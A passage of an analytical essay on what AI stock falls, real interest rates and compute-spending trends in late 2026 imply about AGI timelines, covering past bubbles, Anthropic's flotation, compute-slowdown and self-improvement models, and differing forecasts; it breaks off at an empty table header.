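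Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, warned in The Guardian in January 2026 that progress could stall. If it did, AI shares would probably crash, and the crash would be a good reason to expect AGI later. But outsiders can test new models themselves, so they would usually learn more from the tests than from the crash. Share prices would be most useful as evidence if a company's progress had stalled without the public knowing and people who knew were selling its shares.

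### Earlier booms and their technologies

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Britain had a little over 2,000 miles of railway in 1844, about 6,000 in 1850 and about 9,000 in 1860. Most of the track built in the 1840s opened while share prices were falling. Parliament had already authorised the lines, and shareholders who had paid only a small deposit were legally bound to pay the rest. Even so, companies never built about a third of the authorised mileage.

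The Nasdaq Composite fell by nearly 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. The number of internet users worldwide rose from around 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

Trains and websites already worked when railway and internet shares crashed. Investors were unsure which companies would profit, but few doubted that the technology worked. These cases are good evidence that chatbots and coding agents would survive a crash, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which nobody has built.

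People also like to remember those cases. Fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen, boomed at the same time as the internet. DaimlerChrysler promised to have fuel-cell cars on sale by 2004. Shares in Ballard Power Systems, the leading maker, soared until March 2000 and then lost more than 90% of their value within three years. The cells worked, but they were expensive, and hardly anyone built the filling stations the cars needed. Fuel cells now power perhaps a hundred thousand cars, compared with tens of millions powered by batteries.

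Internet and fuel-cell shares fell by similar amounts in the same crash. Nobody could have told from 2002 share prices alone that the internet would spread worldwide and fuel cells would disappoint.

AI had a smaller boom and bust in the 1980s. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987, after cheaper ordinary computers became able to do the same work. Expert systems also proved expensive to keep up to date. Investors were right to lose faith in that kind of AI, and the crash was useful evidence about AI in the 1990s. But it was very poor evidence about AI in the 2020s, and anyone who concluded from it that computers would never answer questions in plain English was wrong.

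Eugene Fama, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, has argued that nobody can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested this on American industries whose share prices had at least doubled in two years, and found 40 cases since 1928. In 21 of them, prices fell by more than 40% within the next two years, according to Advisor Perspectives (2017). The chance of such a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period was only 14%.

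A crash was therefore nearly four times as likely after a steep rise, but 19 of the 40 industries did not crash. AdvisorAnalyst's *Can You Predict Bubbles?* (2017) gives health-care shares as an example, which had more than doubled by 1978. Fama was also partly right, because Greenwood and colleagues found that returns after a steep rise were not unusually low on average. The 40 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, since several belong to the same episodes, such as the late 1990s.

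The study suggests that a crash is about as likely as not after a boom like this one, so a crash should not surprise even someone who thinks the technology is on course. The study measures prices and doesn't follow what became of the technologies.

Greenwood and colleagues also found warning signs that helped predict which booms would crash, including volatile prices and companies issuing a lot of new shares. AI companies were issuing a lot of shares in October 2026. Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

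### The fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq-100 reached a record high on 6 October. It then fell as companies reported third-quarter results, and by 26 October it was down just over 7%, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Khaleej Times reported that investors had begun to doubt whether the trillions spent on data centres and chips would pay off quickly enough. Much of the money was borrowed, and rising bond yields were making loans more expensive.

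Share prices rose again after the midterm elections of 3 November, but only for a day. Voters in several states had backed limits on data centres, and investors reacted on 5 November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, fell by 4.4%. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 5%, its biggest drop in 19 months.

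Chip and data-centre companies did far worse. Martin reports in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, a Financial Times column, that the memory-chip makers Sandisk and Micron fell by 22% and 17%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 10% that day and had lost 70% since May.

Politics explains this pattern better than doubts about AI's abilities do. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Martin notes that large technology companies that had already secured capacity did relatively well. If investors had decided that AI was a dead end, they would have seen those companies' data centres as a burden.

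Debt also played a part. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record, which suggests lenders were more worried about being repaid. Martin also quotes a strategist at Citadel Securities who expected some projects to move to states more willing to accept them, though finding new sites and power would take time and money. If so, the votes would delay the data centres more than prevent them.

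Next, on 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a personal relationship. His resignation four days later sent the company's shares down again, though he was back in the job by early December. Shares in AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips, rose by 3.7% and 5.6% on the day Nvidia fell, according to Financial Express' *Global AI stocks tumble*, so investors were evidently more worried about Nvidia than about AI.

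One company's scandal can still hurt others, because AI companies finance one another. Nvidia lends to and invests in firms that buy its chips. Martin cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that more than half of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. If one firm has to cut back, others may lose both a customer and a source of money, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI systems.

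News about the wider economy then pushed shares down again. On 25 November, official figures showed American inflation at 3.8%, nearly twice the central bank's target, and investors expected an interest rate rise in December. The White House had also announced new tariffs. The Nasdaq-100 closed about 17% below its October record, after trading even lower during the day. That is well short of the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash.

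A Wall Street Journal report on 4 December came closest to blaming the technology. The newspaper reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. It attributed much of the slowdown to the disappointing debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*.

This time Nvidia's rivals didn't benefit. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* reports that AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia each fell by about 8%. Anthropic's shares were down 6.6% that morning, although we might have expected them to rise if OpenAI's customers were simply moving to a better product. Investors seem to have worried about demand for AI in general. But news also came that day that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late, so we can't tell how much of the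 fall was due to OpenAI.

The December fall is stronger evidence about AI than the other falls, but it is still weak, because GPT-6.2 is one model from one company. OpenAI's GPT-5 also disappointed people in August 2025, and the company released the far stronger GPT-6 Astra about a year later. If several models in a row from different companies did poorly on independent tests, that would be much better evidence of the wall Bengio described.

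### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public was a more direct test of what investors would pay for a company that develops AI. The table shows the figures from its updated prospectus, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

| | First nine months of 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
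|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.5 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss | $5.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Net loss | $25.1 billion | $104 billion |

Of the $104 billion net loss, $94.3 billion involved no cash. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that their holders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed them, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Most of the net loss therefore reflects investors' growing enthusiasm for Anthropic, so the operating loss is a better guide to how its business was doing.

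Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but growth slowed to nearly 50% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Even at 50% a quarter, revenue would grow fivefold in a year. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed this mainly on $5 billion of computing power that it had rented at short notice because customers wanted more than it could supply.

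In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic profitable because more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year. He wrote this a few days before the company published its third-quarter loss. He also noted that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it could survive a bad year in the markets.

Several of Anthropic's backers lowered the valuation they expected as the market fell, from $2 trillion or more in August to $1.5–1.75 trillion by late October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $58–64 billion.

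Kiplinger reports that the final price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. The shares rose at first but had lost much of that gain by 20 November, when they still cost about $89. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so its value had risen by more than half in six months, even after the worst of the fall in AI shares.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors had stopped believing in AI. The flotation also gives some evidence about what insiders thought. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 3% of the shares on offer, and the company sold the rest. People who knew that progress had secretly stalled would have wanted to sell more, though they may not have been free to, and they could still sell later.

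A $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic doesn't show that investors expect AGI either. The company could justify it by selling very good programming and office tools to a large share of the world's businesses.

### What interest rates add

Real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, might be a better signal than share prices, because AGI would affect everybody's finances and not only those of AI companies. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

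If people expect AI to make them much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill them, they have even less. In both cases people want to save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Economists often write this as:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and growth is how fast they expect their consumption to rise each year. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30%, the real rate would be 31%.

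When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same evidence to argue that investors don't expect AGI by 2043. It adds that if they did, shares in companies that AGI could replace should be cheap.

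But nobody is certain, and the effect on interest rates is much smaller when AGI is only possible. Imagine a bond that pays $100 in *T* years. Suppose there is a chance *p* that by then AI will have killed the bond's owner or made her so rich that $100 means nothing to her. The payment is then worthless to her, so she will pay at most a fraction 1 − *p* of the normal price. A lower price means a higher interest rate, and the largest possible rise is about:

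largest rise in the yearly rate ≈ −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Chance of AGI before the bond pays | Largest rise on a 10-year bond | Largest rise on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

Even an investor who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years would add at most 2.3 percentage points to the 30-year interest rate. The 10-year rate is a better test of forecasts that AGI will arrive in the early 2030s, because it would be obviously high if investors were nearly certain of them.

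Real rates have risen considerably since 2023. On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected American government bonds paid 2.78% over ten years and 3.19% over thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). The 10-year rate had risen by about one percentage point in a year, and the 30-year rate was up from roughly 1.5% when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. If AI were the only reason for that rise, investors who saw no chance of AGI in 2023 would now have to see at least a 40% chance of it within thirty years.

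AI is certainly not the only reason interest rates are high. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) points to high inflation and the expected rise in the central bank's interest rate. AI companies have also borrowed heavily, which pushes up interest rates even if they waste the money. The 10-year real rate reached 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly any investors were thinking about AGI. Today's rates are therefore compatible with both a substantial chance of AGI in the next few decades and no chance at all. But they are evidence against most investors being confident that AGI will arrive and make people vastly richer within ten years.

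There are good objections to reading even that much into them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that the effect on saving depends on the kind of growth. If AI gave people more of what they already have, they might save less. But if they expected it to produce something new, such as a treatment that added thirty years to their lives, they might save more to afford it. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs also have a reason to save more, and their saving would lower interest rates.

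The argument from extinction is weaker still. Few people who fear the end of the world take out large loans to spend beforehand, and those who did would be left with the debt if they were wrong. Investors also can't profit from being right about extinction. Someone who expects AI to bring enormous growth in fifteen years can bet on higher interest rates today, but she may lose money for a decade before others agree with her. So Chow and colleagues' second explanation, that markets are wrong, is easier to believe for AGI than for next year's harvest.

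The two market signals also pointed in opposite directions in November 2026. At an auction on the 19th, the 10-year real rate was 2.9%, the highest at any such auction since 2002. An observer could have concluded from interest rates that AGI was getting closer, or from share prices that it was getting further away. Higher interest rates lower share prices whatever AI turns out to be able to do, which is a simpler explanation but can't be the whole one. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that real rates were already rising before September, while AI shares were still climbing to a record.

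## How far AI progress depends on continued investment

A fall in share prices can slow AI progress by leaving companies with less money for compute, even if it is weak evidence about AI itself. The size of the slowdown would depend largely on whether researchers could keep finding better methods with the chips they already had.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how METR's time horizons would change if AI companies' compute grew more slowly. Their model starts from the two ways of making an AI system better. A company can train it with more compute, or it can find methods that get more out of the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. A method that gives the same result with half the compute is worth as much as twice the chips, so the model multiplies the two:

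effective compute = *A* × *C*

*C* is the compute used for training and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. The time horizon, *Y*, then rises with effective compute:

*Y* = constant × (*A* × *C*)^γ

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The next step is to explain where better methods come from. Researchers find them mostly by trying ideas out, and each trial uses compute. The model therefore makes the yearly gain in efficiency depend on *E*, the compute that a company spends on experiments:

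yearly gain in *A* = constant × *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Experiments need far more compute than a model's final training. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of a company's research compute.

If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency soon settles into steady growth too:

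growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

Efficiency and training compute therefore both depend on how fast the company's compute grows. If the company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant shares, the whole model reduces to one line:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast and takes twice as long to double. A company short of chips could not simply rely on better methods, because the shortage would also slow the search for them. If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

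Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Horizons rose with compute at about the same rate in both families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how the makers had balanced each model's size against its training data.

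This supports the model, but it covers only two families, and the researchers estimated many of the horizons from scores on other tests. The gains also seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the check decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute, which the news site The Information had reported in September 2025. On those forecasts, compute would grow at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

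The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The delay also grows if extra compute helps large models less. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that, the delay rose from two years to seven even for one-week tasks.

### How well the forecast has held up

The formula works only if a given amount of compute growth keeps producing the same amount of horizon growth. METR's January 2026 figures make that doubtful. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, more than twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. The world's stock of AI compute had doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The leading companies' research compute may have grown faster than that, but if it didn't, each doubling of compute produced about twice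 as much horizon growth as before.

Reasoning models are the most likely explanation. They were a new kind of method, and a model that assumes efficiency improves smoothly with the number of experiments can't predict when someone will discover such a method. Another discovery like this could make up for a shortage of chips, while a long wait for one could worsen the shortage's effects.

Companies have also raised their spending plans since 2025. Hargreaves Lansdown (2026), an investment firm, reports that analysts' forecasts of what the big data-centre operators will spend in 2028 have doubled since January. The guess of 2033 was therefore probably too late, because the trend was faster than it looked and the slowdown may be smaller.

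The link between compute and progress could still hold from here on. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The table uses that figure, the seven-month doubling of compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that chip prices halve about every two and a half years.

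| What happens to an AI company's compute | Compute doubles every | Horizon doubles every | Time from 12 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows at the recent rate | 7 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| It grows half as fast | 14 months | 8 months | 30 months |
| The yearly bill stays flat while chips get cheaper | 30 months | 17 months | About 5½ years |

Counting from February 2026, models would be able to finish one-month tasks in the spring of 2027, the summer of 2028 or the summer of 2031, all before 2033. These dates are rough because METR's interval for the starting model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the waits could be a third longer or much shorter. By November, some models could reportedly finish tasks that take a working week, about two doublings short of a month.

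A moderate slowdown in spending would therefore delay this milestone by a year or two, and a long freeze would delay it by about four. Neither would prevent superintelligence from arriving eventually, but predictions that it will arrive before 2030 depend on continued investment, even when that assumption is unstated.

### How companies are paying for the boom

Spending is still rising quickly. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put $207 billion into AI-related capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). They expected to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calculated in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that these four companies and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, were set to spend up to $828 billion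 in 2026. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence.

These companies can no longer pay for their data centres out of their profits from advertising, software and online shopping. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, was negative in the third quarter at all five except Microsoft. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. It then burned $9.1 billion in the third, up from $5.9 billion, according to The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

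Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. The company planned to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), a Chinese article on the credit risks of the AI boom. By the end of August, six large American companies had raised more than $400 billion in debt and new shares, nearly all of it for AI infrastructure. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of new shares. On 30 October, the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit from stable to negative.

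The companies have also promised money that doesn't appear in their reported debts. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by the rating agency Moody's, says that five of them had about $770 billion of debt in the middle of the year and another $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which Moody's doesn't count as debt. About $1 trillion of those commitments was for data-centre leases that hadn't yet begun.

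Moody's nevertheless sees little risk of cuts in 2027, when it expects the five and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026), this is partly because the companies have already committed much of the money and would have spent more in 2026 if chipmakers could have supplied enough memory. Four companies with strong credit ratings also account for 85% of the planned spending. CoreWeave, whose lenders are the most nervous, accounts for only a small share.

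Customers are also still buying. Hargreaves Lansdown reported that Google's cloud revenue rose by 103% in a year, Microsoft's by 48% and Amazon's by 39%, and that Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of unfilled orders. The report's author owns shares in Alphabet and Amazon. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American firms between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budgets.

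But some of these orders come from AI companies that depend on investors, so they would shrink if investors put in less money. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, which is one of its investors.

Forecasts for later years also imply that compute will grow more slowly, even without a crash. S&P's research arm expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If they spend about $800 billion in 2026, their spending would need to grow by only about 20% a year to reach that total, whereas it roughly doubled over the past year. JPMorgan expects AI capital expenditure to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off.

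It would take a while to have its full effect. The flat budget in the table describes a company that rents its compute, but data-centre owners keep the chips they bought in earlier years. If the stock of chips has been doubling every seven months, buying at the current rate would double it again in about ten months. The doubling after that would take twenty months, and the next one forty. (This ignores worn-out chips, which would lengthen these times, and falling prices, which would shorten them.)

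A crash could bring the slowdown forward. The same five companies' planned spending uses all the cash they expect to generate from 2026 to 2028, so they would have to fund any further increase from savings, lenders or shareholders. Oracle is the most exposed. It spent $55.7 billion in its last financial year and generated only $32 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, thinks AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stay this high for more than a quarter or two.

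### Sites, power and voters

Some delays have nothing to do with money, so a company that doubled its funding tomorrow couldn't build twice as much next year. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports that chipmakers have sold nearly all the memory for AI systems that they can make in 2027 and 2028. A new data centre may wait years for a grid connection in northern Virginia, and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

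The November elections added a political obstacle. Data centres lost 40 of 41 local votes, according to a count reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites another tracker, which counted 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

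These restrictions vary a lot. One in Kansas is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Others only limit data centres' size or electricity use.

Local bans have so far had little effect on data centre construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects. Their combined capacity is 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to open by 2027. Presumably, many of the bans are in towns where no data centre was planned.

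State-wide moratoriums would be much harder to avoid. The incoming governor of Texas has called for one, and Texas has more room and power for data centres than almost any other state. The bank UBS estimated that pauses could threaten 30% of the capacity expected in 2028. Losing 30% would undo only about half of one doubling. If companies never made up the loss but otherwise kept growing their compute at the same rate, they would be about three and a half months behind.

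### What earlier funding cuts did

AI research has lost most of its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that AI had achieved far less than its supporters had promised, mainly because methods that solved toy problems couldn't handle the huge number of possibilities in real ones. The British government then cut off funding for AI research in all but a few universities.

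DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had given leading AI laboratories a lot of money with few conditions. Congress pressed it to fund work with a clear military use, and in the mid-1970s it cut back. It declined to continue a five-year programme on speech recognition, even though a system at Carnegie Mellon University had reached the programme's target vocabulary of about a thousand words.

AI funding recovered in the early 1980s, after Japan announced a national project to build intelligent computers and the American and British governments responded with their own. By the end of the decade, DARPA was cutting AI funding again and the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed. Japan ended its project in 1992 without achieving most of its goals.

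These cuts damaged careers and dispersed research groups. Geoffrey Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, then left for California because there was so little work in Britain. But research continued where others paid for it. IBM worked on speech recognition throughout the 1970s, using statistical methods that later came to dominate the field. At Bell Labs in 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes.

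Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a larger network of the same general kind, and the result helped start the present era of AI. They trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games. Much of the method was more than twenty years old, but the computing power to use it at that scale had only recently become cheap.

Researchers developed important methods during the two long AI winters, which supports the view that AI would survive another collapse. However, those winters reduced the money for researchers' salaries, while companies and families kept buying ordinary computers and games. Compute (*C* in Whitfill and colleagues' model) therefore kept growing for reasons unrelated to AI. A crash today would slow that growth, because AI is now the main reason anyone buys the most advanced chips. The AI winters are therefore much better evidence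 that the field can survive a loss of money than of how long a loss of compute would delay it.

### What would be left after a collapse

A collapse in AI investment in 2027 would come after companies had installed hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. If creditors then sold these chips or rented them out cheaply, a surviving AI company might get more compute for its money than during the boom. University researchers, who can't afford much compute today, might benefit most.

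This gain would be temporary. AI chips age quickly, and companies usually write them off within about six years. Old chips also use more electricity for the same calculation, so they eventually cost more to run than they are worth.

Chipmakers seem able to survive a slowdown in AI investment. Even if one happens, Korea Investors Service, a rating agency, expects Samsung and SK hynix to make a combined operating profit of nearly $152 billion in 2027, more than three times their 2025 profit, according to The Korea Times. That money could fund new generations of chips for some time, but the companies would have less reason to develop them quickly if their biggest customers had stopped buying.

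Governments could also replace some of the money. The United States spent about $26 billion on the Apollo programme over more than a decade, or very roughly $300 billion in today's dollars. Five companies are now spending well over twice that in a single year. To sustain the whole boom, a government would have to spend roughly as much as the United States spends on defence. It could keep one or two large laboratories going for far less, since much of the industry's compute serves paying customers and several companies are duplicating one another's research.

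Whether the American government would pay to keep AI companies going is a political question. Fear of falling behind China would be a strong reason to do so, and China's government has the same reason to support its own companies. But after the November votes, American politicians would have to defend spending public money on data centres that many voters don't want near their homes.

### Whether AI could improve itself without more chips

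Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that a shortage of experiments limits the search for better methods. But if AI systems could do the research themselves and needed few extra experiments, progress might continue, or even speed up, on a fixed supply of chips. This software feedback loop is the main reason to think that superintelligence could arrive soon even after investment stops growing.

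Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, has since made a detailed case that AI could speed up its own progress without new data centres. A better AI system finds more efficient methods, which let the same chips run more copies of the system or a more capable one. The next round of research therefore has more and better researchers. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency.

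One objection is that a million artificial researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Davidson replies that more efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers would also choose their experiments more carefully and learn a lot from small ones. This seems right for ideas that work the same way at every size. But some methods work in small tests and fail in large models, and finding that out takes larger experiments as the best models grow.

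Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the argument into a condition that researchers can test. They ask what happens to *A*, the efficiency of AI methods, if a company never gets any more staff or chips. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

*s* + *r* × *k* > 1

The letters *s*, *r* and *k* are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first, *s*, is how much existing methods help or hinder the search for new ones. The second, *r*, is how much that search speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and the third, *k*, is how much AI's capability rises as methods improve.

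If the left-hand side is 0.6, then each time efficiency doubles, researchers improve it 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast in absolute terms. They would need to improve it twice as fast to maintain the same percentage growth, so percentage growth gradually slows. If the left-hand side is 1.2, they improve it about 2.3 times as fast, and growth speeds up. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, so whether growth speeds up depends on how much AI adds.

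By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From AI engineers' reports of how much their tools help, they estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% a point since coding agents appeared. These gains compound, and the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 9% a point would make research about 3.3 times as productive in a year, compared with seven times at 15%.

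Even the 9% may be too high. When METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn, it found that staff thought AI sped them up far more than it sped up the company. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising. In a note METR published in 2026, two of them call the whole calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Better methods have already made a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year from METR's horizons, with a range from 2 to 37. But people found most of these improvements, and they had more chips to experiment with every year. The figures don't show how quickly efficiency would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

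A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a closer view of how much AI systems contribute on their own. Entrants have made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then.

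*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low branches. The robot may pick most of the apples and still save little time, because people would have picked those quickly and the high ones take as long as before. This may be why Claude can write most of Anthropic's code without making the company several times faster. Agents that can do harder tasks would change this result, and AI models have improved a lot since March.

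The loop could also strengthen narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become very good at making AI training more efficient without becoming much better at law, medicine or running a warehouse. In that case, superhuman AI researchers could exist for some time before widespread automation. To learn other jobs, AI systems may need data about those jobs, which faster code can't supply.

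It may be hard to tell when the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to an epidemic, which grows when each infected person infects more than one other. The equivalent number for AI depends on how strongly each improvement helps the next, relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. This number could pass 1 before anybody noticed a change in the pace, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1. The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR found could therefore have happened whether or not the loop is self-sustaining.

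The effect of a crash depends on when it comes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research in 2026 still needed a growing supply of chips to keep up its pace, so a long freeze in investment would probably slow it a great deal. If the loop passes the threshold in a few years, a later crash would slow research much less, because companies could keep improving their systems with the data centres they had already built.

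## Why forecasts of arrival dates differ by decades

In November 2026, some of the best-known AI forecasters said that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. In a survey published two months earlier, AI researchers expected that machines would not be able to do every occupation until 2098. The two dates are 71 years apart, but they are for different events. The researchers had also answered nearly two years earlier, before most of the progress that impressed the forecasters.

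### The current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose an all-AI research staff over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

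The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It counts a system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, the system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

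The 2098 date comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the project's latest survey.

Others have given dates in between. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, listed October 2032 as the date for the "first general AI system". In January, FAI had reported the Metaculus date as 2033. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The table also includes the date that Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Mechanize's founders, found plausible in 2023.

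| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Condition | Date | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
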